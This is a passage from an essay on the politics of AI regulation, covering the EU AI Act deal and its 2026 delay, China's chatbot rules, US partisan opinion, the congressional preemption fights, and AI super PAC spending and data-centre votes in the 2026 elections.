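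Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, said that Europe had to regulate applications rather than technology if it wanted to be among the world's leaders in AI. President Macron complained after the deal that Europe would "regulate things that we will no longer produce or invent", and pointed out that Britain would have no such rules. Italy, which had no company comparable to Mistral, stressed innovation and industrial cooperation with France and Germany. Its support suggests that protecting one national champion was not the only motive.

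The paper also contains evidence that the three governments were not simply trying to burden foreign companies. During the negotiations, they rejected an option to make the code binding only on the largest developers, which were mainly American. They wanted the same rules for everyone because they thought customers would trust smaller European companies less if those companies were exempt.

Even so, domestic companies clearly mattered. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had become an adviser to and shareholder in Mistral, warned that the law could kill the company. American firms had also objected. In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested that his company might leave Europe if it could not comply, but he withdrew the threat within days. American lobbying had some success behind the scenes, but the French president publicly backed Mistral's arguments. As in Thailand, a company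 had more success when its case was also about the national interest.

In December 2023 negotiators agreed on duties for developers of all general-purpose models, such as documenting how they built each model. Stricter duties apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. At the time, probably only one or two American models had passed that threshold. Models that anyone can freely download and modify got lighter treatment unless they posed a systemic risk, which suited Mistral.

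European and American interests soon became harder to separate. In February 2024, weeks after all 27 governments had endorsed the law, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which also made a small investment in the company. Some members of the European Parliament felt they had made concessions to a European alternative that was now helping a large American company.

### The 2026 postponement

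In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying some of the act's main duties, and the amendment took effect in July 2026. The table shows which duties were postponed.

| Duties | Who bears them | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | Mostly American developers, and Mistral | August 2025 | No change |
| High-risk uses, such as screening job applicants | European employers, banks and software firms, and foreign suppliers | August 2026 | December 2027 |
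| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | European and foreign manufacturers | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The duties that fall mainly on American companies started on time, while those that affect many European businesses were delayed. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on both sets of duties, but they got a delay only for those on high-risk systems.

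The Commission gave a more ordinary reason for the difference. Companies needed technical standards to show that their high-risk systems complied, but the bodies writing those standards were behind schedule, and several countries had been slow to appoint regulators. But for general-purpose models, the Commission had published a code of practice in July 2025, just before the duties for those models began. This explanation is plausible and would justify a delay whoever owned the companies. American firms and officials had also lobbied for a delay, and American suppliers of high-risk software benefit from it. The amendment is therefore only weak evidence that governments spare home industries.

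European leaders have become more worried about depending on foreigners, and often speak of technological sovereignty. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI investment, including €20 billion for very large computing centres. Abiri cites an April 2025 plan in which the Commission committed to making Europe a global leader in AI. The wish for sovereignty has so far mostly led to promises of money, though it could also lead to lighter rules for European companies or tougher ones for American companies.

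### China and its own AI companies

China's government promotes AI with public money, including a national investment fund of 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) set up in January 2025. It has also written some of the world's earliest binding rules on AI. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could influence public opinion have had to register them with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Since January 2023, companies have also had to label realistic synthetic images and voices. Broader labelling rules for AI-generated content followed in September 2025.

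China's rules for chatbots and other generative AI took effect in August 2023. They forbid content that undermines state power or the socialist system, as well as discrimination and false information. A company must pass a security assessment and register before it offers the public a service that could sway opinion. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. Leading American chatbots are not legally available in China, so nearly all the companies subject to these rules are Chinese.

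The Chinese government's action on its own AI companies is hard to explain if governments spare their national champions. Public blame does not explain it well either, because the government acted before any large campaign against those companies, and would probably not have allowed one. The most likely reason is that the Communist Party saw a danger to itself, because a chatbot that millions of people use can tell them things the party censors.

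China's treatment of tobacco supports this interpretation. The government regulated generative AI within a year of ChatGPT's release but has gone two decades without a national indoor smoking ban. Both industries are domestic, and cigarettes have killed far more Chinese people than generative AI has. But cigarettes bring in revenue and do not threaten the party's control of information. States seem willing to restrict their own industries when those industries threaten something political leaders value, which need not be public health.

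Industry still influenced the details. The draft rules of April 2023 would have made companies guarantee that their training data was accurate. The final version, which seven agencies issued in July, required them only to take effective steps to improve the data. It also exempted systems that companies did not offer to the public and dropped a specific fine, but it kept the bans on political content. The government apparently compromised on rules that would have slowed development, but not on those that protected its own security.

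Chinese officials have other motives. Labels can help people spot fraud, and clear rules may make customers more willing to use AI. Abiri cites the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang's argument that China used its campaign against big internet platforms partly to push them towards core technologies, including AI. In that case regulation was a tool of industrial policy, and the government could promote companies while controlling them.

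China's rules therefore show that a government can regulate companies while it competes with a rival. They are weaker evidence about whether it would accept limits on how powerful AI becomes, because a company that puts some time and money into censoring its chatbot's answers can still build a stronger model.

### How far the pattern holds

Where a tobacco company is based seems to matter less than who depends on it. Britain is home to British American Tobacco and Imperial Brands, yet it introduced plain cigarette packets in 2016. By then the companies made hardly any cigarettes in Britain, so the law threatened few British jobs. Australia, the first country to introduce plain packets, did so in 2012, when foreign companies owned all its main suppliers. Both cases fit the view that economic interests determine government action, though both countries also had strong health campaigns and a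 public that had long distrusted the industry.

Thailand is the best evidence that it matters whether an industry is foreign, because anger at American pressure helped pass laws that also restricted a Thai company. But Thailand had a coup at the same time, and no other country compared here went through the same sequence of events. In Europe, governments' concern for domestic companies weakened and delayed rules but didn't prevent them. China regulated its domestic companies early, for its own reasons.

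With so few cases, any of these differences could have another cause. China and Thailand differ in their political systems as well as in how they manage their tobacco monopolies, and the EU has only one AI law. The evidence fits the limited claim that domestic interests often affect exemptions and deadlines but do not reliably determine whether a government regulates at all. Researchers could test the role of blame more directly with an experiment. They could describe the same harmful AI system to all participants, tell some that a domestic company made it and others that a foreign one did, and ask how strict the law should be.

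## Blame and party politics over AI in the United States

Most of the companies that build the leading AI models are American, so the United States has more jobs and money at stake than any other country when it decides how strictly to regulate them. Majorities of both parties could come to blame these companies, much as they came to blame cigarette makers. Or Americans could divide by party, as they did over climate change, until a person's vote predicts whether they see any danger. A law is more likely to outlast a change of government if both parties support it.

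### What Republicans and Democrats think

Opinion on AI in early 2026 looked more like opinion on tobacco. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, a survey of 1,330 citizens in February and March, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% said it had done too much. The share who said "too little" was 77% among Democrats, 72% among independents and 53% among Republicans. Even among people who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country, 43% wanted more regulation.

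A 24-point gap between the parties is sizeable, but most issues divide Americans more. The survey also asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost to Donald Trump in 2024, would have handled eight issues better than he had. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought so. That 65-point gap was the narrowest of the eight, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. About a fifth of each party's supporters said Harris would have done about the same on AI, which suggests that many people do not yet connect the issue with either party.

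The parties reached this rough agreement from opposite directions. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) describes Pew surveys on whether the growing use of AI made people more concerned than excited. Among Democrats, the share who were more concerned rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025. Among Republicans, it fell from 59% in 2023 to 50% in 2025. The near-equal figures for 2025 may only mark where the two trends crossed, in which case the parties are still dividing over AI and have not reached a settled consensus.

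Pew also found that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 33% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. Pew asked in March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office, so the answers probably reflect views of the president more than views of AI. Democrats and Republicans who disagree about whether to trust the government could still want the same rules.

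Republicans and Democrats have moved further apart in their views of AI companies. In the Axios Harris ranking of the reputations of 100 well-known companies, OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, according to The Washington Times (2026). Nvidia, Meta and X also became more popular with Republicans relative to Democrats. Still, 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had improved in the past year, compared with 44% of Republicans, so the newspaper exaggerates when it says Democrats have "almost no favorable view" of AI companies.

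This resembles the politics of oil more than that of cigarettes, but it may have little to do with the dangers of AI. People may be judging companies partly by which party they seem to support. Several technology executives became visibly friendly with Trump after his election, and Elon Musk, who owns X, worked for him. Anthropic had a gap of only one point. Earlier in 2026, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its products after it refused to let the government use them for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic first appeared in the ranking that year, though, so nobody can tell whether the dispute changed its reputation.

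Ideology seems to matter less outside party politics. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 Americans. Participants chose between pairs of invented proposals whose features varied at random, so the researchers could measure how much each feature mattered. Participants chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. People on the left and right did not differ significantly in this preference or in their general support for regulation. People who thought AI was risky supported regulation more strongly.

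The result gives some reason to hope that a partisan split can be avoided, but it doesn't rule one out. It concerns left–right ideology, which is not the same as party loyalty, and it combines countries with very different parties. Perceived risk can also become partisan. If Republicans came to think AI was safe because their leaders said so, both perceived risk and party would predict support for regulation.

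### What each side fears

People who agree that AI is dangerous may have different dangers in mind. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to sort the harms described in 7,893 articles that 69 American news outlets published between January 2022 and October 2024. The table shows the share of articles that mentioned each kind of harm.

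| Harm | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Economic, social and environmental damage | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

The figures for right-leaning outlets come from only about 460 articles, and the study could not include paywalled articles. The examples are more informative than the percentages. Right-leaning outlets wrote that the government might use AI to "push a leftist agenda", and that Google's Gemini had drawn the American founders as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets wrote about AI that spread far-right conspiracy theories and mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour. Each side worried that the other would control the technology, so the out-group in these stories was often the opposing political camp rather than the industry.

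Such fears can lead to opposite rules. Colorado passed a law in 2024 to prevent AI from discriminating in decisions such as hiring and lending. In July 2025 Trump signed an order against "woke AI" in the federal government. The order treated some efforts to correct for discrimination as the problem. If a survey's only question is whether the government has done too little, supporters of the law and supporters of the order would appear to agree.

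Allaham and his co-authors found that right-leaning outlets tended to write about AI destroying humankind or escaping control, while left-leaning outlets wrote more about AI systems that did not work properly. Contrary to the usual expectation about the parties, warnings of catastrophe did not come mainly from the left as late as 2024.

### What happens when politicians take a position

A politician might see an opportunity in a worried public that neither party has won over. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested whether political messages about AI and automation would mobilise people. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in the weeks before the November 2024 American election. Some participants read a statement by a fictitious politician, and the rest read none.

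The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote the technology. The pessimistic one predicted worse conditions and fewer jobs, and promised to protect workers. The balanced one said the future was uncertain and promised to do both. Participants then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they themselves would sign one of three petitions matching the statements.

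| Statement | Change in share who wanted intervention | Change in share willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | No significant change |

Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. A three-point fall therefore means that about one in fifteen would-be signers dropped out. The fall came mainly from people with no clear opinion about AI beforehand. Only about 3% of the sample actually signed on the petition website.

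Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicians have good reason to be hesitant to talk about AI. Doing so changed what people wanted but didn't make them more willing to act. It also weakened existing opinions, because optimistic statements mostly moved pessimists and pessimistic statements mostly moved optimists. A party therefore gains little by using AI to rouse its supporters. A follow-up survey of 2,991 participants two months later found no remaining effect on policy views.

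The results are less discouraging for politicians who want to warn people about AI. The pessimistic statement increased support for intervention the most and did not significantly reduce willingness to sign, so the title's claim that politicising AI reduces mobilisation applies to only two of the three messages. But the warning did not produce a clear mandate, since all three statements, including the reassuring one, slightly raised support for redistribution.

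The fictitious politician also had no party. The experiment therefore shows what happens when somebody takes a position on AI, but not what happens when Democrats and Republicans take different positions, which is what changed opinion on climate change. The study also dealt with jobs, and finished before data centres became a common subject in local elections.

### Congress and the states' AI laws

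In Congress, the main fight has been over preemption, the power of a national law to override state laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, led the effort with Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington. Tennessee had recently passed a law to protect musicians from AI copies of their voices.

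The senators were less united than the vote suggests. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had pushed for the ban, voted to remove it once he saw that he had lost. Blackburn had agreed to a shorter ban a day or two earlier before changing her mind. Still, 17 Republican governors had objected to the ban, so the opposition crossed party lines. Many of them wanted to protect the states' powers, and others were worried about children or artists. A senator could vote against the ban without blaming the AI industry.

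*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that Republican leaders looked for another way to pass the ban that November. When that failed too, Trump acted without Congress and issued an executive order on 11 December 2025. The order set up a group of government lawyers solely to challenge state AI laws and cut off some broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous", according to *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that a president cannot cancel state laws.

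Pressure can weaken a state law even if no court strikes it down. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI law. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced it with a weaker law that mostly requires telling people when AI is in use. Democrats held both the legislature and the governorship, so party alone does not explain the change. Employers and technology companies had lobbied against the original law since it passed.

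Members of Congress introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The most prominent proposals offered federal safety rules in exchange for limits on the states.

| Proposal | Who was behind it | Effect on state laws | Position at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, 2025 | Republican leaders | No enforcement for ten years | Senate removed the ban, 99 to 1 |
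| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Three-year freeze on laws about AI development | Other House Democrats rejected it |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | John Thune and Ted Cruz (Republicans), Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) | Overrides them | Talks had stalled in September |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte and Trahan | No new duties for developers in three areas | Trahan wants to let stricter state laws stand |

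The June draft would have required twice-yearly audits of the largest developers. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that unions and consumer groups objected to the freeze on state laws. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

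The Senate draft was tougher on the industry. It would have required developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes, and would have let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, which draws on Reuters. The senators disagreed over who should run the safety tests and, according to Gold (2026) in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, over how far the law should go. The talks had stalled by the end of September, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

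Democrats then published their own plans. On 7 October Cantwell proposed a framework for catastrophic risks, as Roll Call reported in *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). The same day, a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

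The elections of 3 November gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027. *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Senate Democrats were discussing how to set rules for AI quickly. Members of both parties also formed a group to write AI safety legislation (Wheatley, *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*, 2026).

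The FRONTIER Act is now the leading bill in the House. It would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, hire outside auditors or report incidents. States could still protect children and regulate the businesses that use AI. On 19 November Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which the federal law would set a minimum and states could go further. Congress had still not passed any law overriding state AI laws.

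Many members of both parties accept that AI companies need some rules. Their disputes are mostly about whether the federal government or the states should write them. The disagreement partly follows party lines, but Republican governors and a few Democratic members of Congress are exceptions.

### The industry's money in the 2026 elections

Super PACs are campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Those focused on AI spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in 2026, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). They fell into two main camps. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife together gave another $25 million.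 Public First wants stronger safeguards and gets much of its support from Anthropic. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports that both sides also spent on races for state office.

Each network set up one arm to support Democrats and another to support Republicans. Their donors evidently wanted allies in both parties, which polluters had in Mildenberger's account of climate politics.

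Many reports of the results combine AI money with cryptocurrency money. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side these industries backed had lost nine of the twelve competitive races with a declared winner. But about $170 million of the two industries' $250 million came from crypto. More than $64 million of the crypto money went on a failed attempt to keep Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat, out of the Senate. That race accounts for most of the $74.7 million the two industries spent on the losing side.

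The next table shows only the AI networks' spending in competitive races, using figures from Sataua and White. Some of the money went to primaries.

| Race | Network | Candidate it helped | Approximate spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future and an allied group | Darline Graham, Republican | $4.8 million | Lost |
| Montana, 1st District | Leading the Future | Aaron Flint, Republican | $590,000 | Lost |
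| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future | Laurie Buckhout, Republican | $509,000 | Lost |
| Florida, 25th District | Leading the Future | Jared Moskowitz, Democrat | $260,000 | Won |
| Florida, 25th District | Public First | Scott Singer, Republican | $857,000 | Lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First | Rhett Marques, Republican | $960,000 | Lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First | Pete Ricketts, Republican | $274,000 | Won |
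| Colorado, 8th District | Public First | Manny Rutinel, Democrat | $600,000 | Won |

Only one of the six Republicans won, while both Democrats did. The candidates' party predicts these results much better than whether their backers wanted strict or light rules. A third group, the conservative Alliance for a Better Future, supported Republicans who lost Senate races in Michigan, Iowa, Maine and Kansas. Gioino (2026) reports in *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics’* that big donors with other interests also did badly that night. The results therefore don't show how voters judged AI.

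South Carolina offers the best evidence that the AI industry's support had become an embarrassment. White's estimate of the AI money there is lower, at about $4.1 million, but that was still the most the industry spent on a competitive general election. Annie Andrews, the Democrat, called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points in a state that usually elects Republicans. Her choice of insult suggests she didn't think voters admired the industry, though it is harder to say how many votes it won her.

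The networks seem to have noticed the risk. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Most of the rest had gone to primaries. Leading the Future then put most of its general election money into safe seats. This may show that it feared a backlash, but giving money to likely winners is also a common way to gain access to them, and it makes a group's success rate look impressive. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that the main crypto network won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, and 10 of the 18 competitive races.

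The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York City. Alex Bores had co-written New York's AI safety law, and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes punishing legislators who propose state rules as one aim of such spending. Public First spent about $15 million supporting Bores. He lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In October Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

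### The votes against data centres

On the same day, voters voted against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The measures were in ten states, according to a CNBC count cited by Political Wire (November 2026). These are the American AI industry's clearest defeats at the polls, and they are easier to interpret than the results for Congress because voters were not choosing between candidates or parties.

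People who vote against data centres do not necessarily oppose AI. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (November 2026) reports that opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. Voters might reject a chemical plant for the same reasons. Someone can use a chatbot every day and still not want a data centre nearby. In the Annenberg survey, 49% opposed new data centres in their area and 21% supported them, but 67% had used AI in the past month.

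Fear of AI may have added to the opposition, since people tolerate a nuisance more readily if they value what it produces. To measure how much it added, a pollster could describe the same data center to everyone but tell some people that it would train AI models and others that it would store hospital records. If both groups opposed it about equally, the opposition would be mainly to its local effects.

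Like non-smokers in the 1970s, the neighbours of a data centre bear a burden they did not choose, from a product that other people use. Towns and counties also acted on second-hand smoke well before Congress did. But a smoking ban removed the smoke, whereas a company refused by one town usually builds its data centre somewhere else. The refusal protects local residents but does nothing about fraud, lost jobs or loss of control over AI, unless so many places refuse that companies cannot build the computing power they want.

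The issue had begun to enter national politics by the end of 2026. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thinks anger over data centres helped shape some important races. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, says AI was rarely the main issue of the campaign. Both can be right, because an issue that is rarely the main one can still decide a close race where it affects people directly.

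### Companies that warn about their own product

Unlike the cigarette makers, several leading AI companies have warned the public about their own products. People disagree about whether these warnings are candid or strategic.

One argument that AI companies are being candid about the risks is that many of the people who run them worried about advanced AI before they had anything to sell. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they disagreed with its approach to safety. Anthropic has also acted against its commercial interests by supporting state safety laws that apply to itself, and it gave up government business when it refused to let the military use its models without limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First, according to Sledge. Anthropic gave millions more to a related nonprofit, on condition that the money not go to elections.

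Sceptics answer that making a product sound frightening also makes it sound powerful, which attracts investors. They also suspect that large companies want rules that small competitors can't afford to follow. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Smaller cigarette companies suspected Philip Morris of a similar motive in 2009.

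Andreessen had made a similar argument in a 2023 essay, using the economist Bruce Yandle's story of "Baptists and bootleggers". Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported them because they profited from selling it illegally. Andreessen put sincere believers in AI risk in the first group and company leaders who would profit from regulation in the second. He has a stake too, because his firm invests in AI start-ups.

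The details of the laws can help distinguish the two motives. A company that wanted to burden small rivals would prefer rules that applied to everyone. California's 2025 law on catastrophic risks, which Anthropic endorsed, places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so Anthropic's support is hard to explain as an attack on start-ups. But Anthropic already published the kind of safety plan that the law requires, so supporting the law committed it to little that was new.

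OpenAI is a better example for sceptics. In May 2023 Altman told the Senate that the government should license the most powerful models. Two years later he told senators that requiring official approval before release would be "disastrous". OpenAI's president later financed the campaign for lighter rules. OpenAI may have changed its mind about the danger or about what China would do, but the change also suited its commercial interests.

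Motives can be mixed, and voters may care less about them than about whether the warning is true. The warnings may also shift political responsibility. After an accident, a company that had asked for regulation could point out that Congress never passed any. An injured person could reply that nobody forced the company to build the system while it waited.

The warnings have also split the industry. For decades the cigarette companies mostly worked together to defend themselves, but in 2026 two groups of AI companies and investors paid for rival campaigns. Legislators who want stricter rules can quote one company against another, and legislators who oppose them can dismiss the warnings as marketing.

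### "Doomers" and other labels

People who oppose strict regulation often call those who warn of catastrophe "doomers". Sacks said in August 2025 that the "Doomer narratives were wrong", and Andreessen described the AI risk movement as a cult in his essay. Some critics on the left also see the movement as a sect of rich technologists whose talk of the far future distracts from present harms.

A label like "doomer" turns the people who warn about a danger into an out-group, whereas in the history of AIDS the out-group was the people thought to have the disease or spread it. The label gives listeners a reason to reject the warning without examining it, because accepting it would mean joining a strange and unpopular group. It also groups together people who disagree with each other. Some want to stop AI development, others want a few weeks of testing before each release, and some run AI companies.

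A label divides the parties more if it also suggests a political side. Sacks accused Anthropic of trying to bring in "woke AI" through laws in Democratic states, which also gave Republicans a reason to distrust the company's safety warnings. The messenger's politics can have a strong effect, as they did in Myrick's experiment with warnings about China.

There is little direct evidence that the word "doomer" changes opinions, and most voters may never have heard it. It probably matters more among officials, donors and journalists, who know the people involved. Prominent Republicans have also warned about AI, which makes it difficult to present the fear as a Democratic eccentricity. Josh Hawley, a conservative senator from Missouri, joined the Democrat Richard Blumenthal in proposing mandatory tests for advanced AI in 2025, and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon campaigned against the ban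 on state AI laws.

Supporters of regulation also label their opponents, calling them "accelerationists" or "tech bros", and some treat anyone who doubts that AI could cause extinction as if the industry were paying them. People who sincerely think the danger is small may find this as insulting as worried researchers find "doomer".

### Should advocates avoid taking sides?

Many advocates of AI safety want to keep the issue out of party politics. Jeffrey Heninger's history of environmentalism supports this approach. He thinks American environmentalists lost Republicans partly by relying on Democratic allies. His account suggests cultivating legislators in both parties, choosing spokespeople whom each side already trusts, and keeping AI safety separate from either party's wider programme. An advocate might talk to conservatives about children and national security, and to liberals about jobs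 and discrimination.

A federal AI safety law passed before January 2029 will almost certainly need Republican support, however large the Democratic majority in the House. Trump can veto bills until then, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Most bills also need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes. In an Annenberg survey, more than half of Republicans said they wanted more regulation, so Republican support is attainable.

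Others think advocates should accept a partisan fight. An issue that neither party champions can remain a low priority for everyone, even if most voters have an opinion on it. Parties have the money, volunteers and discipline to turn an opinion into law. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist who worked on the Annenberg survey, saw "real potential rewards to either party" that could persuade the public it had the right approach. If Democrats pursue those rewards, an advocate who insists on neutrality may have less influence over the bills they write.

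The split may also be beyond advocates' control. Republicans' concern about AI had fallen by nine points before Congress voted on any major safety bill, as the party's leaders grew closer to the industry. Trump could still have promised to beat China and remove regulations even if advocates had been strictly neutral. Heninger's supporters could answer that, whatever a president says, advocates can avoid confirming that safety is the other party's cause.

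Bipartisanship also has drawbacks. Every draft with sponsors from both parties offered to limit state laws in some way, and critics thought the June draft gave up too much. Messages tailored to each party can also build a coalition that agrees on the need for rules but not on their content. For example, a conservative who fears left-wing censorship by AI and a liberal who fears racist lending software might both sign a petition for AI rules, then vote against each other's bills.

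Even people who expect an AI catastrophe within a few years probably have reason to seek Republican votes in Congress. A federal bill that only Democrats support is likely to be the slowest route, because it would have to wait for another president. California and New York, however, can pass safety laws with Democratic votes alone, and those laws affect companies that sell their products across the country. The two strategies conflict when Republicans in Congress ask, in exchange for their votes, for a federal law that would cancel the state ones.
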